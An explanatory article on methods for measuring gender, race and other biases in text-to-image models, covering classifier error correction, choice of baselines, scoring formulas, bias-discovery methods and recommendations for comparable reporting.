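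Raters agree more when the questions are simpler. In *ContextBias*, three people recorded how often visible features appeared in sets of ten images. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.91), and their consensus agreed with the automatic labels (kappa 0.82). In the IMPLICIT-Bench human study, the correlation between Qwen3-VL's scores and human ratings was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but 0.51 for the remaining categories. The human raters also agreed less with each other on some of the remaining categories, such as disability.

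Some disagreements show what the machines can miss. An image of a person driving a golf cart to help someone at a resort got an average stereotype score of 4.25 from people and 0 from Qwen3-VL. Dai and colleagues suggest that people recognised a racial stereotype about service staff. An image of a woman in an office with hunting trophies on the wall got an average of 0.42 from people and 4 from Qwen3-VL, apparently because the model treated the trophies as masculine.

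### Errors from an accurate classifier

Even a good classifier distorts the shares that it measures. Let p be the true share of women, and let α_w and α_m be the chances that the classifier labels a woman and a man correctly. Teo and colleagues show that the expected measured share is

q = p · α_w + (1 − p) · (1 − α_m)

Suppose that 70% of the people in the images are women, and that the classifier correctly labels 95% of women and 99% of men, for an average accuracy of 97%. The measured share of women is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.01, or 66.8%. The first term is the women whom the classifier recognises, and the second is the men whom it mistakes for women.

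Teo and colleagues measured the real error by having people label thousands of generated faces. A classifier with about 97% average accuracy missed the true share by 4.98% on images from StyleGAN2, an older face generator. When CLIP labelled images from Stable Diffusion, the error reached 9.14%. These errors are relative to the true share, so a 5% error on a share of 60% is 3 percentage points.

If the classifier's accuracy is known for each gender, the formula can be reversed:

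p = (q − (1 − α_m)) / (α_w + α_m − 1)

In the example, (0.668 − 0.01) / 0.94 gives back 0.70. Teo and colleagues based a correction called CLEAM on this model of the errors. It reduced the 4.98% to 0.62% and the 9.14% to 0.05%. CLEAM depends on the classifier being about as accurate on generated faces as on its test images.

They also point out that some published fairness improvements, including one of 2.35%, are smaller than these errors. That is good reason to doubt the exact figures, but the improvements may still be real. If the classifier makes the same kinds of error on both models, the formula shrinks the difference between them but doesn't reverse it.

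Classifier errors cause more distortion in measures that look for a single exception. If a model draws only men and the classifier mislabels 3% of them as women, the measured share of women is 3%, but a set of 20 images will appear to contain at least one woman 46% of the time. OpenAI's 2025 tables count prompts that ever produce a second gender. The bias section of the addendum gives no error rate for its labels, so some of the apparent variety could come from labeling mistakes.

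### Inferring gender and race from appearance

A more basic objection is that nobody can read gender or race from a face. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) notes that generated people have no identity beyond the picture and argues that race and ethnicity "can never be inferred from images", so it uses the terms "gender presentation" and "skintone".

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) accepts that a classifier can't misgender someone who doesn't exist, but warns that measuring gender this way still makes it seem normal to sort people by appearance and reinforces ideas about how men and women should look. It prefers less direct methods, such as comparing pictures with clusters of other pictures, as Luccioni and colleagues did. Fraser and colleagues labelled perceived attributes by hand, allowed "gender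 neutral" and "no information" as answers, and kept their labels private so that nobody could use them to categorise real people.

These objections change what a result means more than they undermine it. "86% male" should be read as meaning that 86% of the people look male to the judge. That figure is still relevant to stereotyping, because viewers also see only the picture.

Measured bias can depend on whether a study classifies people by race or skin tone. With 4o image generation, 85% of prompts for individuals produced more than one racial group in 20 images, while 96% produced more than one skin tone. Skin tone may be a more reliable measure, but a study that uses it instead of race will miss a model that draws only light-skinned people of one ethnicity when it could draw several ethnicities.

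The number of categories also affects the score. If a score includes categories for babies and children, a realistic set of images of accountants can't be spread evenly across the age groups. Park and colleagues rechecked their results with ages grouped into young, middle-aged and older adults. Six models scored between 0.667 and 0.728, compared with 0.748 to 0.897 in the main check with GPT-4o. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large went from the lowest score to the second highest, and FairPro's improvement on Qwen-Image shrank from 0.044 to 0.001.

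### The mix that counts as unbiased

*Newer Is Not Fairer* found that SDXL drew women in 31% of its pictures of hair stylists. This is 19 percentage points below an even split but 61 points below the 92% of US hair stylists who are women. The same pictures can therefore look moderately or extremely biased, depending on the baseline.

Labour statistics don't always give a single reference value either. The reference for "cleaner" in that study is 46% women, an average of janitors and building cleaners (about 29%) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). A model that drew women 46% of the time would match the average exactly, but it would show 17 percentage points too many women if "cleaner" means a janitor and 43 too few if it means a housekeeper.

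The reference also depends on which country's labour data are used. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared pictures of 75 professions with both US and global labour data. With either reference, the image generators exaggerated the share of men in stereotypically male professions but stayed close to the labour data in stereotypically female ones. The statistical evidence for this difference was weaker with global data (F = 7.30) than with US data (F = 14.46).

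Studies also differ in whether they measure a shift towards men or an exaggeration of the majority gender. If a model draws 10 percentage points too few women for every job, it exaggerates the majority in mostly male jobs and reduces it in mostly female ones. The average exaggeration can then be zero even though every job has shifted towards men. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion models, which nearly always exaggerated male majorities but more often reduced female ones, whereas Flux models more often exaggerated both.

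Researchers can also measure a model's bias relative to its training data. In the caption-matching study, most of Stable Diffusion 1.4's apparent bias amplification disappeared when the researchers chose more comparable training images.

### From labels to a score

Three common formulas answer different questions about the same labels. For an attribute with k possible values and shares p₁ to pₖ, they are:

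- Normalised entropy, the score defined near the start, which runs from 0 for a single value to 1 for an even mix.
- Normalised fair discrepancy, √Σ(pᵢ − 1/k)² / √(1 − 1/k), which is 0 for an even mix and 1 when every image shows the same value.
- Heterogeneous-output frequency, the percentage of prompts that produce more than one value in a fixed number of images.

A higher score is better for entropy and heterogeneous outputs but worse for fair discrepancy. Entropy is also less sensitive to small imbalances than fair discrepancy. With two genders, a 60:40 split has an entropy of 0.97, close to the ideal of 1, but a discrepancy of 0.20, where the ideal is 0.

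It matters even more whether a study calculates the score for each prompt or pools all the images first. Consider three invented models, each tested on many prompts, with enough images that chance has little effect on the shares:

| | Men, all images | Entropy, pooled | Entropy, average per prompt | Discrepancy, average per prompt | Prompts with both genders in 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
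| 79% men for every prompt | 79% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 99% |
| Only men for 79% of prompts, only women for the rest | 79% | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 95% men for half the prompts, 95% women for the rest | 50% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 64% |

As with the veterinarians on farms and in cat clinics, pooling hides the last model's strong defaults. The final column makes this model look fairly flexible because even a prompt that produces a man 95% of the time will produce at least one woman in 64% of sets of 20 images. With ten images per set, the figure would be 40%, and with 100 it would be over 99%. OpenAI acknowledges that generating more images improves this measure.

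The distinction probably explains a discrepancy in OpenAI's addendum. For individuals, 4o image generation drew 79% men and 21% women, a split with an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27. Averaging the entropy of each prompt could give the lower figure if each prompt produced nearly all men or nearly all women. OpenAI doesn't state how it combined the prompts, so this is an inference.

Two other results support it. The 54% of prompts that produced only one gender would each score 0, so the other 46% would need to average about 0.59 to give 0.27 overall, which corresponds to a plausible split of about 86:14. For groups, where every prompt produced both genders, the two ways of calculating should give similar results, and they do. The pooled split of 56:44 has an entropy of 0.99, and OpenAI reports 0.95.

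### Letting a model choose what to measure

For all these scores, someone has to decide in advance which attributes to count. A study that measures only gender and race won't show that a model gives nearly all its nurses face masks. Open-ended methods use a language model to suggest other attributes to check.

*TIBET* (2023) asks a language model which attributes a prompt might bias in the images, and what the alternatives would be. For each attribute, a vision-language model then answers a question about the images, such as "What is the socioeconomic status of the person in the image?" This covers more attributes than a fixed list, but the answers can be unreliable. *BiasConnect* cites an error rate of 18% for this step.

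OpenBias, a method from 2024, takes its prompts from a collection of real captions. According to Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, this means that it can find only the biases that those captions bring out. Their own method searches for new prompts:

1. A language model writes a varied set of prompts, and the image model makes several pictures from each.
2. The language model also writes variations of each prompt that spell out different readings. For a nurse, these could specify gender, race and surroundings.
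3. CLIP measures how well every variation matches every picture, and a formula combines the results into one score.
4. The program keeps the prompts with the most biased scores, writes altered versions of them, adds some random new prompts and repeats the process.

If Sᵢⱼ is the match between variation i and picture j, the score is

B = ½ [Q(maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ) + Q(maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ)] / mean(S)

Here maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ is the score of the picture that best matches variation i, and maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ is the score of the variation that best matches picture j. Q takes a low percentile, so it picks out variations that no picture shows and pictures that no variation describes. A lower B means more bias.

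Cohen and colleagues tested the score on Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of occupations. Its ranking of the occupations correlated at 0.72 with the size of the majority group in US labour statistics, compared with 0.68 for Luccioni and colleagues' measure. Replacing CLIP with either of two other encoders lowered the correlation to 0.62 or 0.63, a bigger difference than the one between the two methods.

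The score also depends more on the range of the pictures than on their balance. One picture of a male nurse is a good match for every variation that describes a man with his other features, even if all the other pictures show women. The language model's variations take the place of a reference distribution, so if none of them describes a nurse working in a prison, the score won't count that picture as missing. These methods are therefore better for discovering a bias than for measuring how strong it is.

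### What OpenAI now publishes

In 2025, OpenAI named heterogeneous outputs and entropy as key metrics of its progress towards more representative images. Its two 2026 system cards, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, report neither metric and focus on prompts designed to break the company's rules. A request for "a doctor" breaks no rule, so these tests don't show who appears when a prompt doesn't state gender or race.

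The newer card also marks which differences from version 2.0 are statistically significant and warns that automatic labels may contain errors. The 2025 bias tables had no margins of error and didn't give the number of prompts.

Balestrio and Dai and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, have tested newer systems. They used different prompts, labels and scores than OpenAI did, so their results can't show whether OpenAI's systems have improved on the 2025 figures.

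### What a comparable report should state

Dai and colleagues recommend a protocol for their benchmark that would prevent several of these problems. It calls for at least three seeds per prompt, identical settings for every version of a scene, and judges from two model families. It also requires researchers to report how many requests a model refused. For any study of defaults, a report that others could compare with their own would need to include:

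- the exact prompts, the model version and date, and any rewritten text that reached the image generator
- the guidance scale and other settings
- the number of images per prompt and a margin of error
- how many requests produced no image, or an image that didn't match the prompt
- the exact question put to the judge, including whether it could answer "cannot tell"
- the judge's error rate for each group on a hand-labelled sample of generated images
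- the reference distribution and the reason for choosing it
- the share of each label for every prompt, before any formula combines them

The shares for each prompt are the most useful figures to publish, because other researchers can use them to calculate whichever score they prefer. If OpenAI had published them in 2025, anyone could have checked how an entropy of 0.27 was calculated from a share of 79% men.
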